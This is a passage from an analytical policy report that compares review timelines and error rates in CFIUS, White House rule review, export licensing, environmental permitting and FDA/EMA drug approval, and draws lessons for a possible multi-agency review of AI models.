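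The harm from requiring consensus is clearest in enforcement. The agencies that monitor an agreement can order a company to fix a problem, but all CFIUS members must agree before the committee imposes a fine. Officials told GAO that reaching agreement strained their resources and delayed action. They blamed the lack of a written procedure, since the published guidelines had no timetable, no list of officials who had to concur, and no process for settling disputes. As of October 2023, CFIUS had publicly reported only two fines for breaking mitigation terms, of $1 million and $750,000. Treasury officials say most violations are minor, but they admit that agencies count them differently.

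Requests to end an agreement also typically took many months, partly because nobody had settled what evidence would justify ending one. This fits the prediction that conditions stay in place after they are needed when several agencies must agree to change them.

GAO recommended written procedures for both problems. By February 2025 the agencies had settled on how to end or amend agreements and had promised to look for candidates every two years. They ended 23 agreements that year. But the procedure for fines, which was meant to make agreement easier, was still a draft in April 2025, and GAO noted that the Treasury needed the committee's consensus to finish it. An AI review that relied on conditions would face the same difficulty unless lawmakers decided beforehand who could enforce and lift them.

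### Nippon Steel and US Steel

The best-documented dispute inside CFIUS concerned the Japanese company Nippon Steel's agreement in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. U.S. Steel had also received a bid from an American rival, Cleveland-Cliffs, which the leaders of the United Steelworkers union preferred. Much of the public detail comes from *Petition for Review* (2025), the lawsuit that U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel later brought against the government. It is one side's account, though it relies heavily on public statements with known dates.

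The companies filed their notice in March 2024. On 14 March, before CFIUS opened the case, President Biden announced that US Steel should stay in American ownership, so he can't have based that view on the committee's review. He gave no national security reason. The union endorsed him for reelection six days later.

Over the summer, the companies withdrew and refiled their notice, and said they were willing to accept conditions. On 31 August, CFIUS sent them a 17-page letter with its first account of the risks. CFIUS was mainly concerned that Nippon Steel might make decisions that reduced American steel production. The companies called this a pretext, pointing out that US Steel doesn't supply the military and can't make plate thick enough for armor.

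The companies were too dismissive when they argued that such concerns have nothing to do with national security. Congress has told CFIUS to consider domestic production needed for defense and the capacity of domestic industry to supply it. A decline in steelmaking could affect either, so there was a security question to examine. But it is unclear whether anyone was free to examine it. The companies say CFIUS staff described themselves as being in "listen mode", with no authority to discuss terms. That would be unusual, since CFIUS staff routinely negotiate conditions.

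The companies offered to keep the headquarters in Pittsburgh, give American citizens a majority on US Steel's board, maintain production capacity and stay out of the company's decisions on trade complaints. On 23 December 2024, Khalil (2024) reported for the Associated Press, CFIUS told Biden that it had failed to reach consensus. The companies believed that Defense, State and the Treasury thought the proposed agreement would deal with any risk, and that the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, led the opposition. If that is right, a trade office prevented a clearance that the Defense Department would have given. Tai's office had relevant knowledge of the risk that a foreign owner would discourage US Steel from bringing trade complaints, but it had less reason to overrule the Pentagon on what the military needs.

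The companies improved their offer on 30 December, halfway through the president's 15-day decision period. Linklaters thinks the offer came too late, and that its ten-year limit made it less valuable because the concern was an industry's long-term survival. Biden blocked the deal on 3 January 2025. In his *Statement on the President's Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition* (2025), he argued that a domestically owned steel industry is a national security priority and essential for supply chains. The order was only the ninth of its kind in the history of CFIUS, and the first against a buyer from a close ally, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Biden Issues Order Blocking the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel* (2025).

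The companies sued three days later. In April, President Trump told CFIUS to restart its review of the deal from the beginning. The agencies reported on 21 May, still divided. A White House official said most of them believed conditions could probably address the risks, according to Reuters, as cited in *National security panel split on risks of U.S. Steel deal* (Troy, 2025).

On 13 June 2025, Trump allowed Nippon Steel to buy US Steel on the condition that the companies sign a national security agreement matching a draft the government had sent them that day (*Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, Federal Register, 2025). The government also received a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto certain company decisions, though the order doesn't mention this share.

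| | Winter 2024–25 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | No consensus | No consensus, but a reported majority for conditions |
| Finding on the threat | Nippon Steel might act to impair national security | The same |
| Finding on conditions | None that they would be enough | Enough, if the companies sign |
| President | Biden, publicly opposed since March 2024 | Trump |
| Result | Blocked | Approved with an agreement and a golden share |

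The committee was split both times, and both presidents found the same threat. Trump's finding is weaker confirmation of Biden's than it seems, because he could impose conditions only if he found a threat. The president, the agency heads, and the terms had changed.

The change in terms may have had a security reason. A government share need not expire, which could resolve the objection to the ten-year offer, and a veto over company decisions is easier to enforce than a promise. But Biden's agencies could have asked for something similar, and the companies say the agencies never sent a draft agreement. The committee's evidence seems to have had little influence on the January result. The June approval is better supported, since most agencies reportedly backed it, but the share in the company also looks like something the government demanded in return for its consent.

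The agencies had little reason to negotiate in 2024 because everyone knew what their superior wanted, and a referral would lead to a block whatever terms they reached. Approval came 456 days after the filing, nearly four times the 120 days allowed for one notice.

In Global Competition Review's *Nippon Steel/US Steel approval raises questions over politics, precedent and process*, former CFIUS official Jonathan Gafni said that both the block and its reversal should raise concerns about political interference in a historically technocratic process. In August 2025, the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter asking GAO to examine how well agencies monitor mitigation agreements, and whether considerations other than national security had come to influence them. The courts did not rule on whether a president may decide before the review begins, because the companies dropped their lawsuit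 once they had their deal and the judges dismissed it on 30 June 2025 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Steel v. Biden*, 2025).

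## Clearance of rules, export licences and permits across agencies

Almost every CFIUS deal goes to the same nine agencies, so it is hard to tell whether the number of reviewers determines how long a review takes. The White House's review of regulations and the Commerce Department's review of export licences are slightly more informative, because both slowed sharply in some years while the procedure stayed the same. Environmental permits take much longer than either, and the causes of delay are harder to separate.

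### White House review of regulations

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires federal agencies to send drafts of significant regulations to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, before issuing them. OIRA passes each draft to other departments and White House offices for comment, and may then clear it, ask for changes or return it. The other departments cannot veto the draft, but OIRA is supposed to settle conflicts between departments before a rule comes out, so a strong objection can delay the rule.

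OIRA has 90 days to review a rule, which the budget director can extend once by 30 days. The head of the agency that wrote the rule can also request an extension, which OIRA apparently believes can be of any length. The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013) reports that OIRA often asks agencies to make this request, and that OIRA seems to face no consequences when it is late.

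The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies government procedure, commissioned Curtis Copeland to measure how long reviews took. The table combines his findings with figures from ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations and Statement Regarding Administrative Practice and Procedure* (2013) and the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*.

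| | Before 2012 | 2012 | First half of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average review | 50 days (1994–2011) | 79 days | 140 days |
| Agencies whose rules waited over 90 days on average | 2 (2011) | 7 | 17 |
| Reviews that took over 90 days | 68 (2010) | 133 | 93 |

The 140-day figure exaggerates the delays in 2013, because OIRA counts a review only when it ends. An office that completes ten reviews of 30 days each has an average of 30 days. If it also finishes one rule that has been waiting for three years, its average rises to about 127 days, although it has done more work. OIRA was clearing old files in 2013, and the number of reviews that had been open for more than a year fell from 51 in mid-May to 27 in mid-September. An agency can also lower its average by no longer working on its hardest cases, since abandoned files are never counted.

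The figures also leave out informal reviews, so they are too low. OIRA sometimes asked to see a rule before the agency submitted it, and the Center for Effective Government notes that these reviews often lasted many months or even years. That time did not count towards the 90 days.

### Why the reviews slowed

Copeland interviewed senior officials at eleven agencies and promised them anonymity. Some told him the White House did not want costly or divisive rules issued before the 2012 election. Others said other departments took longer to comment, or that OIRA's analysts kept asking for more information and treated too many rules as significant. OIRA was also reluctant to return rules formally, so unfinished reviews stayed open. Several officials blamed staff cuts, and one thought OIRA needed twice as many desk officers, according to an extract in the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *CSS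 Calls for OIRA Reforms to Enable Public Protections Agenda*.

Of these causes, only the slower comments from other departments come directly from sharing the decision. The same order was in force for the 18 years when reviews averaged 50 days, so interagency comment can't by itself explain why the average nearly tripled. But it may have made the other causes worse, because when every office is short of staff or nervous about an election, a process that waits for the slowest office is delayed more than one that waits for a single office.

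Copeland could identify causes of delay from his interviews, but not how many days each one added. The people he interviewed worked for the agencies that were waiting, and may have noticed OIRA's faults more readily than faults in their own drafts. ACUS concluded that several causes could combine to delay a rule. Three years later, *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, still described the relative weight of these causes as unknown.

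The recovery in review times is better evidence than the interviews. Howard Shelanski became head of OIRA in June 2013 and made reducing long reviews a top priority. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014), the number of rules under review fell from 141 to 105 by the following March, and the number that had waited over a year fell from 38 to 21. The order and the 90-day limit had not changed. The election was over by then, which may also have helped. Fourteen rules had still been waiting for more than two years, and the Center suspected that they conflicted with the president's policy in ways that were hard to resolve. More staff or a firmer timetable would not have sped those up much.

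ACUS recommended that OIRA give the commenting departments a timetable. It also proposed that if OIRA could not finish a review in a reasonable time, it should, within 180 days at the latest, explain the delay publicly or return the rule. Every department could still comment under both changes.

In 2025, OIRA reviewed 449 rules, and a review typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. Capstone's *The Courts, the Calendar, and the Cost of Trump's Regulatory Ambition* found that review times in Trump's first year back were close to those in Biden's first year. But in October 2025, OIRA set a limit of 28 days for most actions that remove or loosen regulations, according to JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*, so it now has much less time to review them. That may be reasonable for repealing an unused form,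 but removing a safety rule can do as much harm as writing a bad one. A president who wanted AI models released quickly could shorten their review in the same way, without removing any agency from it.

### Whether review made the rules better

OIRA can ask an agency to change a rule before clearing it, but counting the changed rules would reveal little about quality, because a small change of wording and a rewritten safety limit would both count as changes. The count also would not show which department asked for a change or whether the rule did more good afterwards.

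A better test of OIRA's review may now be possible. Independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to be exempt, but OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) extended the review to them. In May 2025 OIRA completed its first review of an FCC rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. Researchers could compare these agencies' rules before and after the change, for example by how often courts struck them down or how closely their costs matched the forecasts. However, a new president changed the agencies' leaders and goals at about the same time, which weakens the comparison.

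### Export licences: disputes without a veto

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, shares most of its ordinary licensing work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. President Clinton set the procedure in Executive Order 12981 in December 1995, and Congress wrote its deadlines into law in 2018. BIS has nine days to examine an application and refer it to the other departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. BIS must settle every application or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting a few kinds of delay, such as time spent waiting for the exporter to answer a question.

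Under the order, published in the Federal Register (1995), a department that misses its 30-day deadline counts as having no objection. A reviewing department therefore can't stop an export by not responding, but BIS can, because the exporter may not ship without a licence.

If the departments disagree, the case moves up a ladder.

| Level | Who decides | How |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce civil servant | After hearing Commerce, Defense, Energy and State; a few technologies go to a majority vote |
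| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries of the four departments | Majority vote; after a tie, the chair's earlier decision stands |
| Export Administration Review Board | Senior officials, chaired by the Commerce Secretary | Majority vote |
| President | The president | Alone |

A department that disagrees with a decision can appeal to the next level, but none of the four has a veto. In the earlier example, the intelligence agency that wanted strict terms of 8 could delay a release and argue for its view, but it would need the support of a majority or the president to get those terms.

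Disputes between agencies over export licences are rare. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, wrote in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that about 1% of applications traditionally reached the committee and that departments appealed 5% to 10% of its decisions. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2022*, the committee reviewed 446 of 40,765 applications (1.1%), and departments appealed 33 of those cases. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023* lists 614 reviews out of 37,943 applications (1.6%) and 45 appeals.

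The average licence application took 37 days in 2022 and 38 in 2023, including the time the other departments needed. Disputes barely affect this average, because even if each one added 60 days, disputes over 1.6% of applications would raise it by only about one day. Exporters who asked BIS for an official ruling on their product's export category waited an average of 201 days in 2023, although those rulings fall mainly to BIS and a licence can involve four departments. Four departments can evidently be quicker than one if they have a timetable and most of their cases are easy.

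A frontier AI model would be a harder case, however. Almost half of the applications in 2023 were for firearms or less sensitive military goods such as aircraft parts, and the departments had decided thousands like them before. In 2022, applications to export to China took about 77 days, against about 40 for all cases, according to testimony reported by the South China Morning Post. The procedure was the same, so the difficulty of the cases probably accounts for most of the gap, though the figures don't show whether more departments reviewed the China applications.

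New rules also produce more disputes. Kim says departments mostly escalate cases that raise new questions or fall under unclear rules. When the government restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC in 2019 and 2020, it did not make clear which licences to approve, and the committee had to handle a very large number of cases. The rate of disputes over AI models would probably start well above 1% and fall as officials built up precedents.

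### Who wins the disputes, and on what evidence

Some members of Congress think the ladder favours exporters. A December 2023 report by the House Foreign Affairs Committee called for majority votes at the Operating Committee, especially on exports to China, and cited a 60% rise in decisions without consensus between 2017 and 2019, according to *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win-at-All-Costs Approach* (2024). Kim had criticised an earlier proposal that she thought would let one department's view dominate. She wrote that most of the chair's decisions followed unanimous recommendations, and that when she went against the Defense Department, its recommendation lacked factual support or did not meet the legal test for a denial.

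Kim was defending her own decisions, and outsiders can't check which side is right because the files are secret. A majority vote would end the chair's power to overrule three departments. But it would help Defense only when Defense could persuade others to join it, so it might not make licensing much stricter.

Even the number of disputes is an unreliable measure of disagreement. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), officials from the reviewing departments said they had sometimes recommended denial because a dispute would force BIS to share more information. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few people at the other departments can access. Energy Department officials said they did not always know that a report existed.

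Poor access to evidence about a buyer slows the work and weakens the case for redundancy, because officials at another department can't catch a mistake about the buyer if they never see that evidence. The 30-day limit makes this worse, since a department that spends two weeks looking for a file has only about half its time left to read it.

A department may also approve a licence on conditions that are later removed. The Defense Department identified seven licences from which it said BIS had removed conditions agreed by the Operating Committee. Defense officials discovered this only when they looked up the old licences as precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of them and said those conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the sale. BIS may have been right, but the licences it issued differed from those the other departments had agreed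 to. GAO recommended that BIS consult them before changing conditions, and the Commerce Department agreed.

### The licensing backlog of 2024 to 2026

Export licences now take much longer to process. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023. Defense, Energy and State were the main reviewers throughout, so adding departments can't explain the longer processing times.

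The average processing time for BIS licence applications rose from 38 days in 2023 to 60 in 2024, under Biden, and 62 in 2025, so 22 of the 24 extra days came before Trump returned to office. The 2023 figure covers a fiscal year and the later ones calendar years, which makes the comparison less exact but can't account for a jump that large. Critics tend to blame the Trump administration for the increase. In July, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter that contrasted the 2025 figure with the 2023 one and complained that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely.

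Staffing doesn't explain the timing of the earlier rise, though a shortage may explain why BIS could not absorb harder cases or new rules in 2024. GAO found that the BIS office that handles licences had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while applications rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023. That raised the workload from about 114 applications per post to 174. BIS already had that workload in 2023, when it still decided the average application in 38 days. The Senate letter says that the Commerce Department has since lost about a fifth of its staff.

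The average for 2025 probably understates the later problem because it counts an application only once BIS decides it. The same way of counting made OIRA's average overstate its problem. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported that BIS put applications on hold in February 2025 while it waited for new political appointees.

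Exporters report much longer waits than official figures show. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of 31 companies in early 2026, found that 56% faced average reviews of more than 180 days and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. More than half had lost business because of the delays, and several had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS just to learn the status of their applications. Small exporters are less able to pay for such access.

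CSIS reached the companies through trade associations that want faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to answer. Two-thirds of the companies were in the semiconductor industry. Their answers can be accurate even though the overall average is 62 days, because most licences have nothing to do with chips. The chip companies' experience is probably the closer comparison for a review of AI models.

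Surveys suggest that BIS, the lead agency, was a bigger obstacle to export licences than the departments it consulted. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to wait at the final approval stage for policy guidance from the leaders of BIS. The US-China Business Council (2026) found that 30% of the companies it surveyed thought BIS kept to its procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, while 47% thought so of the other export control agencies. Both findings rest on the beliefs of applicants, who can't see inside the review.

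Part of the slowdown was deliberate. BIS says it stopped "rubber-stamping" applications. In the last nine months of 2025, it granted 16 new licences for companies on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that pose a security risk, while the Biden administration had granted more than 2,100 in total. Someone who thinks the old approvals were dangerous will see some of the delay as necessary for better decisions. But companies also benefit from prompt refusals, and stricter policy doesn't explain slow reviews for allies. Chip licences for countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

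In 2026, Representatives Meeks and Issa proposed a bill requiring BIS to decide licence applications within 90 days (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*). The regulations already require BIS to settle or refer applications within 90 days, so repeating the limit may change little. The bill's reports to Congress and its audit of the licensing process look more useful, especially if they show how long each department has held each file. CSIS similarly proposes that an outside body monitor whether each stage meets its deadline, which it could do without seeing the applications' sensitive contents.

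### Environmental permits

A large project that needs federal approval, such as a mine or a highway, may require an environmental impact statement. One lead agency writes the statement, while others comment on it or decide on their own permits. The White House Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years and a median of three and a half. The Council measured from the agency's public notice that it would prepare a statement to its final decision.

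Those years include any time the developer spent redesigning the project or looking for money. Difficult projects also tend to involve more agencies, so even if projects with more agencies took longer, the agencies might not be the cause. A pipeline that crosses several rivers and a national forest would take longer to study however many agencies reviewed it.

The two power-line agreements that Freeman and Rossi described come closer to a test, because the same nine agencies signed both and only the second set a joint timetable. But Freeman and Rossi wrote too soon after the second agreement to measure its effect.

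In 2023, Congress applied a similar approach to impact statements in general. A lead agency must now set a schedule with the other agencies, prepare a single document with them and normally finish within two years. If the agency misses the deadline, the developer can go to court. Comparing reviews before and after this law could show how much a joint timetable helps, but the Trump administration has since repealed the Council's regulations on impact statements, so the law's effect will be harder to isolate.

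A dated log would help more than any of these comparisons. If the lead agency recorded who had the file each day, whether the developer, a particular agency or a senior official making a political decision, an auditor could add up how long each one held it. Agencies reviewing AI models could keep such a log from the start, since they handle only a few models at a time.

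## Drug approval: what faster and slower review did to safety

Records of investment, rule and export reviews are much better evidence of how long officials took than of whether they decided well. Drug approval leaves better evidence of both kinds of error, approving a harmful drug and delaying a useful one. Doctors and manufacturers report harm from a drug after it goes on sale, and researchers can estimate what patients lost while a useful drug waited for approval. In the United States, one agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a company may sell a new drug, so most of the American evidence concerns how fast a single approver should work. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews many of the same drugs, and comparing the two agencies comes closer to showing what a second approver adds.

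### The deadlines of 1992

For two decades before 1992, the FDA worked without binding time limits, and critics complained that it took too long to approve useful drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications and spend the money on staff. In return, the FDA agreed to act on nine in ten applications within 12 months, or within six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement or treat a disease with no satisfactory therapy. After 1997, the limit for non-priority drugs fell to 10 months.

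If the FDA misses its deadline, the review continues and the drug stays off the market. The FDA can also meet the deadline by refusing a drug, which sends the company back to do more work. No law requires the agency to be on time, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted, but repeated lateness could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. Neither the EPA's chemical reviewers nor the White House's regulatory office faced a comparable penalty.

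The FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months before the Act to 9.9 months after 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. But Congress had introduced deadlines and money for reviewers at the same time, and the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to separate the effect of staffing from that of deadlines. Using data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting in each month of review. In their model, 100 more employees were associated with a roughly 10% higher chance of approval in any month. The deadlines bunched approvals around particular months. For priority drugs, the chance of approval in the sixth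 month was eight times what it was in the fourth, and nearly twelve times what it was in the eighth. Reviews before the Act had no such peak. For other drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month and moved to the tenth when the limit did, a shift that is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Researchers disagree about whether this bunching harmed patients. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. It counted how many later left the market for safety reasons and how many received a boxed warning, the most serious caution on an American drug label. The 2012 study repeated the comparison, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty, the company's experience and the year of application.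 *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) counted withdrawals, boxed warnings and FDA safety announcements together.

| Study | Drugs compared | Result for drugs approved near a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) | Approved up to 2005 | Odds of withdrawal 5.5 times as high, of a boxed warning 4.4 times |
| Carpenter and colleagues (2012) | 337 approved 1993–2007 | Odds of withdrawal 6.9 times as high, of a boxed warning 3.3 times |
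| Downing and colleagues (2017) | 222 approved 2001–2010 | 1.9 times as many safety events |

The large ratios for withdrawals are imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The standard error in the 2012 study implies a plausible range of about 1.5 to 32 for the true ratio. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, that range would mean withdrawal of between 3% and 39% of drugs approved near a deadline. Misclassifying a few drugs could change the estimate substantially.

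FDA officials, including the economist Clark Nardinelli, disputed the 2008 result soon after it appeared. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later challenged the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the study's data contained several clear errors and that it left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Carpenter and colleagues had themselves reported that their results varied somewhat with the choice of model, though no version showed significantly fewer safety problems near a deadline.

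The FDA's staff know its files better than outsiders do, but they were defending their own work. Downing's team worked separately, and its estimate is smaller and more precise, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.1. The drugs it studied overlap with those in the 2012 study, so the two results aren't fully independent. A modest link between late approval and later safety problems seems likelier than either a sevenfold difference or none.

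Even a solid link between approval near a deadline and later safety problems would not prove that rushed review caused them, because difficult drugs may both take until the deadline to review and be less safe.

Better evidence on haste comes from the timing of approvals. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of approvals, more than double the average for other months, although no regulator they knew of had a formal year-end target. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. Neither surge appeared in countries that don't celebrate the holiday.

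Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved just before these informal deadlines had significantly more reported adverse effects, including deaths. The effect was stronger in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December and had more left to clear. December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies had not timed their applications to get a decision then. Reports of harm also rise with the number of people taking a drug, and the study could only partly control for this.

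Deadline pressure probably affects the last stages of a review most. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely to consult its outside advisory committees about drugs reviewed under the deadlines than about earlier drugs. In 2003, government inspectors reported staff complaints that the agency rushed to finish drug labels at the end of a review. Even when approval is the right decision, a bad label can hurt patients, for example by omitting a dangerous drug interaction.

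If several agencies must finish reviewing an AI model by the same date, they may all rush at the end. The shared deadline would then make their mistakes less independent than one would expect from separate staffs. Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies that would also suit a joint review. Regulators could spread their approvals more evenly over the year, or re-examine some of the drugs approved in a busy period before giving the final go-ahead.

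### More time and more staff

A short review is different from one that is rushed at the end. Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as drugs with longer reviews. Some of the quickly reviewed drugs were probably simple ones, but the result still casts doubt on the idea that extra months alone make approval safer.

The groups also overlap, since a priority drug approved in its sixth month has both a short review and an approval close to its deadline. If the two effects multiply, it should have about 0.87 times as many safety events as a drug whose long review ended well away from a deadline. On these figures, the drugs of most concern are those approved after a long review and shortly before a deadline.

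The Act as a whole may not have made drugs less safe. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after 1992. Nardinelli also co-wrote this paper. The deadlines could still have done some harm, because the fees also paid for more reviewers, whose work may have offset it.

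Some dangers may escape any review of the evidence available before approval. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (2017), another study with FDA authors, Schick, Miller and colleagues found that drugs with priority review or an initial boxed warning were more likely to have serious problems later. Other easily measured facts from the review generally did not predict them. A side effect that affects one patient in 20,000 is unlikely to appear in a trial of 3,000 people, so a second agency reading the same trial would probably miss it too.

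These studies compare review times, staffing levels and proximity to a deadline within one agency. None varied the number of approvers, and none of the factors they compared is a proxy for adding a sign-off.

### What earlier access was worth

Downing's data also show how hard it is to say what counts as a false approval. About a third of the 222 drugs had at least one safety event over a median of 11.7 years. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) lists 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals. A boxed warning often means doctors have learned to use a worthwhile drug more carefully. If only the withdrawn drugs count as false approvals, the FDA's error rate was about 1%.

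The harm from delay is easier to overlook, because nobody files a report when a patient dies waiting for a drug. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access under the 1992 Act was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit, they estimated that drugs submitted under the Act and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of about 56,000 years of life. On these figures, the gains were at least two and a half times the losses.

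This calculation favours speed in two ways. It converts economic gains to patients and companies into years of life, although what people pay for a drug is only a rough guide to its effect on their health, and it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, estimated that approvals rushed before informal deadlines caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not observe what patients gained from getting those drugs sooner. They accept that hurried reviews could do some good if regulators are generally too cautious.

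How cautious a regulator should be depends on the disease. The FDA normally allows at most a 2.5% chance that a useless drug would pass its trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated the best limit for 25 of the deadliest diseases, weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, the limit was 24% to 28%, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so by their calculation the usual limit was too lax.

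This is the same trade-off between errors that determined how many reviewers were worth having in the earlier calculation. The result also suggests an alternative to adding approvers, since a single agency can cut false approvals by demanding stronger proof. However, applying a stricter standard to the same evidence always holds back more good products. A second reviewer with separate evidence might find a danger that a stricter review of the original evidence would miss.

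For serious diseases, the FDA can grant "accelerated approval" based on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company later confirms that patients do better. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later gave 33 of them ordinary approval, 11 left the market, and eight still had accelerated approval. Only two withdrawals were related to safety, but 36 of the drugs needed some later safety action, usually a new warning. A limited preview of an AI model similarly allows earlier access in exchange for continued checks, provided that someone has the staff to do them.

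### Two agencies judging the same drug

The FDA and the EMA decide separately for their own markets, so comparing their decisions is the nearest thing to a test of a second sign-off. Kashoki and colleagues, officials from the two agencies, compared decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that the FDA initially declined a drug the EMA approved in eight cases, and the EMA initially declined a drug the FDA approved in one. Paquet puts their agreement at 91% on first decisions and 98% after companies had resubmitted or asked the agency to reconsider. Two disagreements remained, both over drugs that only the EMA approved.

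If American law had also required the EMA's approval, it would have initially stopped one extra drug among these 107 applications, a blood cancer treatment that the EMA later approved. Requiring the FDA's approval in Europe would have stopped eight extra drugs at first and two for good. A second sign-off would therefore have added very little to the protection provided by the FDA, the stricter agency. It would have changed more in Europe, though some of those changes may have been false refusals.

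High agreement doesn't prove that both agencies were right. Two independent reviewers who were each wrong about one drug in twenty would agree about 90% of the time, but so could two who made many more mistakes, if they usually made the same ones. The agencies often work from the same trials. *FDA first to global follow-on* found that 19 of 28 EMA approvals that followed fast-tracked FDA approvals of cancer drugs rested on the same main trials, with a difference in at least one part of the analysis. In the same study, Australian approvals that matched the FDA's in every respect took a median of 394 days, against 382 for other Australian approvals, so following another regulator's judgment did not bring faster decisions.

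The agencies disagree much more when the evidence is thin. Both have programmes that give promising drugs extra help before the main trials are complete. *Considering Global Development* reports that when companies applied to both programmes, the agencies gave the same answer for 112 of 176 products, or 64%. Random answers would have matched about half the time. The paper compared what companies had submitted for 58 of the products with different answers, and only seven had given the agencies different data. Some disagreements came from differences in policy or in the treatments already available in each region, but others must have come from reading the same data differently.

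A second opinion could therefore matter more for an AI model, because the evidence may look more like an early file than a finished trial. But disagreement between reviewers doesn't show which one is right.

*Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) describes cases where one agency approved a drug that the other refused. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because it reduced a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The EMA refused it. Biogen had stopped both main trials early because they seemed unlikely to succeed, later analyses of the data conflicted, and scans showed side effects in the brain. The company abandoned the drug in 2024, before a follow-up trial could settle whether it helped patients. An EMA veto over US approvals would have spared American patients a doubtful drug. But the EMA also refused Leqembi, a related drug that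 the FDA had approved in 2023, and then reversed its decision in November 2024.

A regulator may also refuse a drug for reasons unrelated to safety. The FDA turned down Hepcludex, a hepatitis D treatment that the EMA had approved in 2020, over manufacturing and delivery, and asked for no new evidence on safety or benefit. A second approver applies all of its own requirements, and any one of them can delay the product.

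Most drugs sold in only one of the US and European markets were never refused in the other. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) traced 814 FDA approvals of treatments for rare diseases between 2011 and 2023. By the end of 2023, the EMA had not authorised 271 of them, but it had refused only nine of those. For most of the rest, the company had apparently never applied, probably because it expected too little profit in Europe. The number of refusals therefore can't show how many companies Europe's approval rule deterred, or how many would have stayed away without it.

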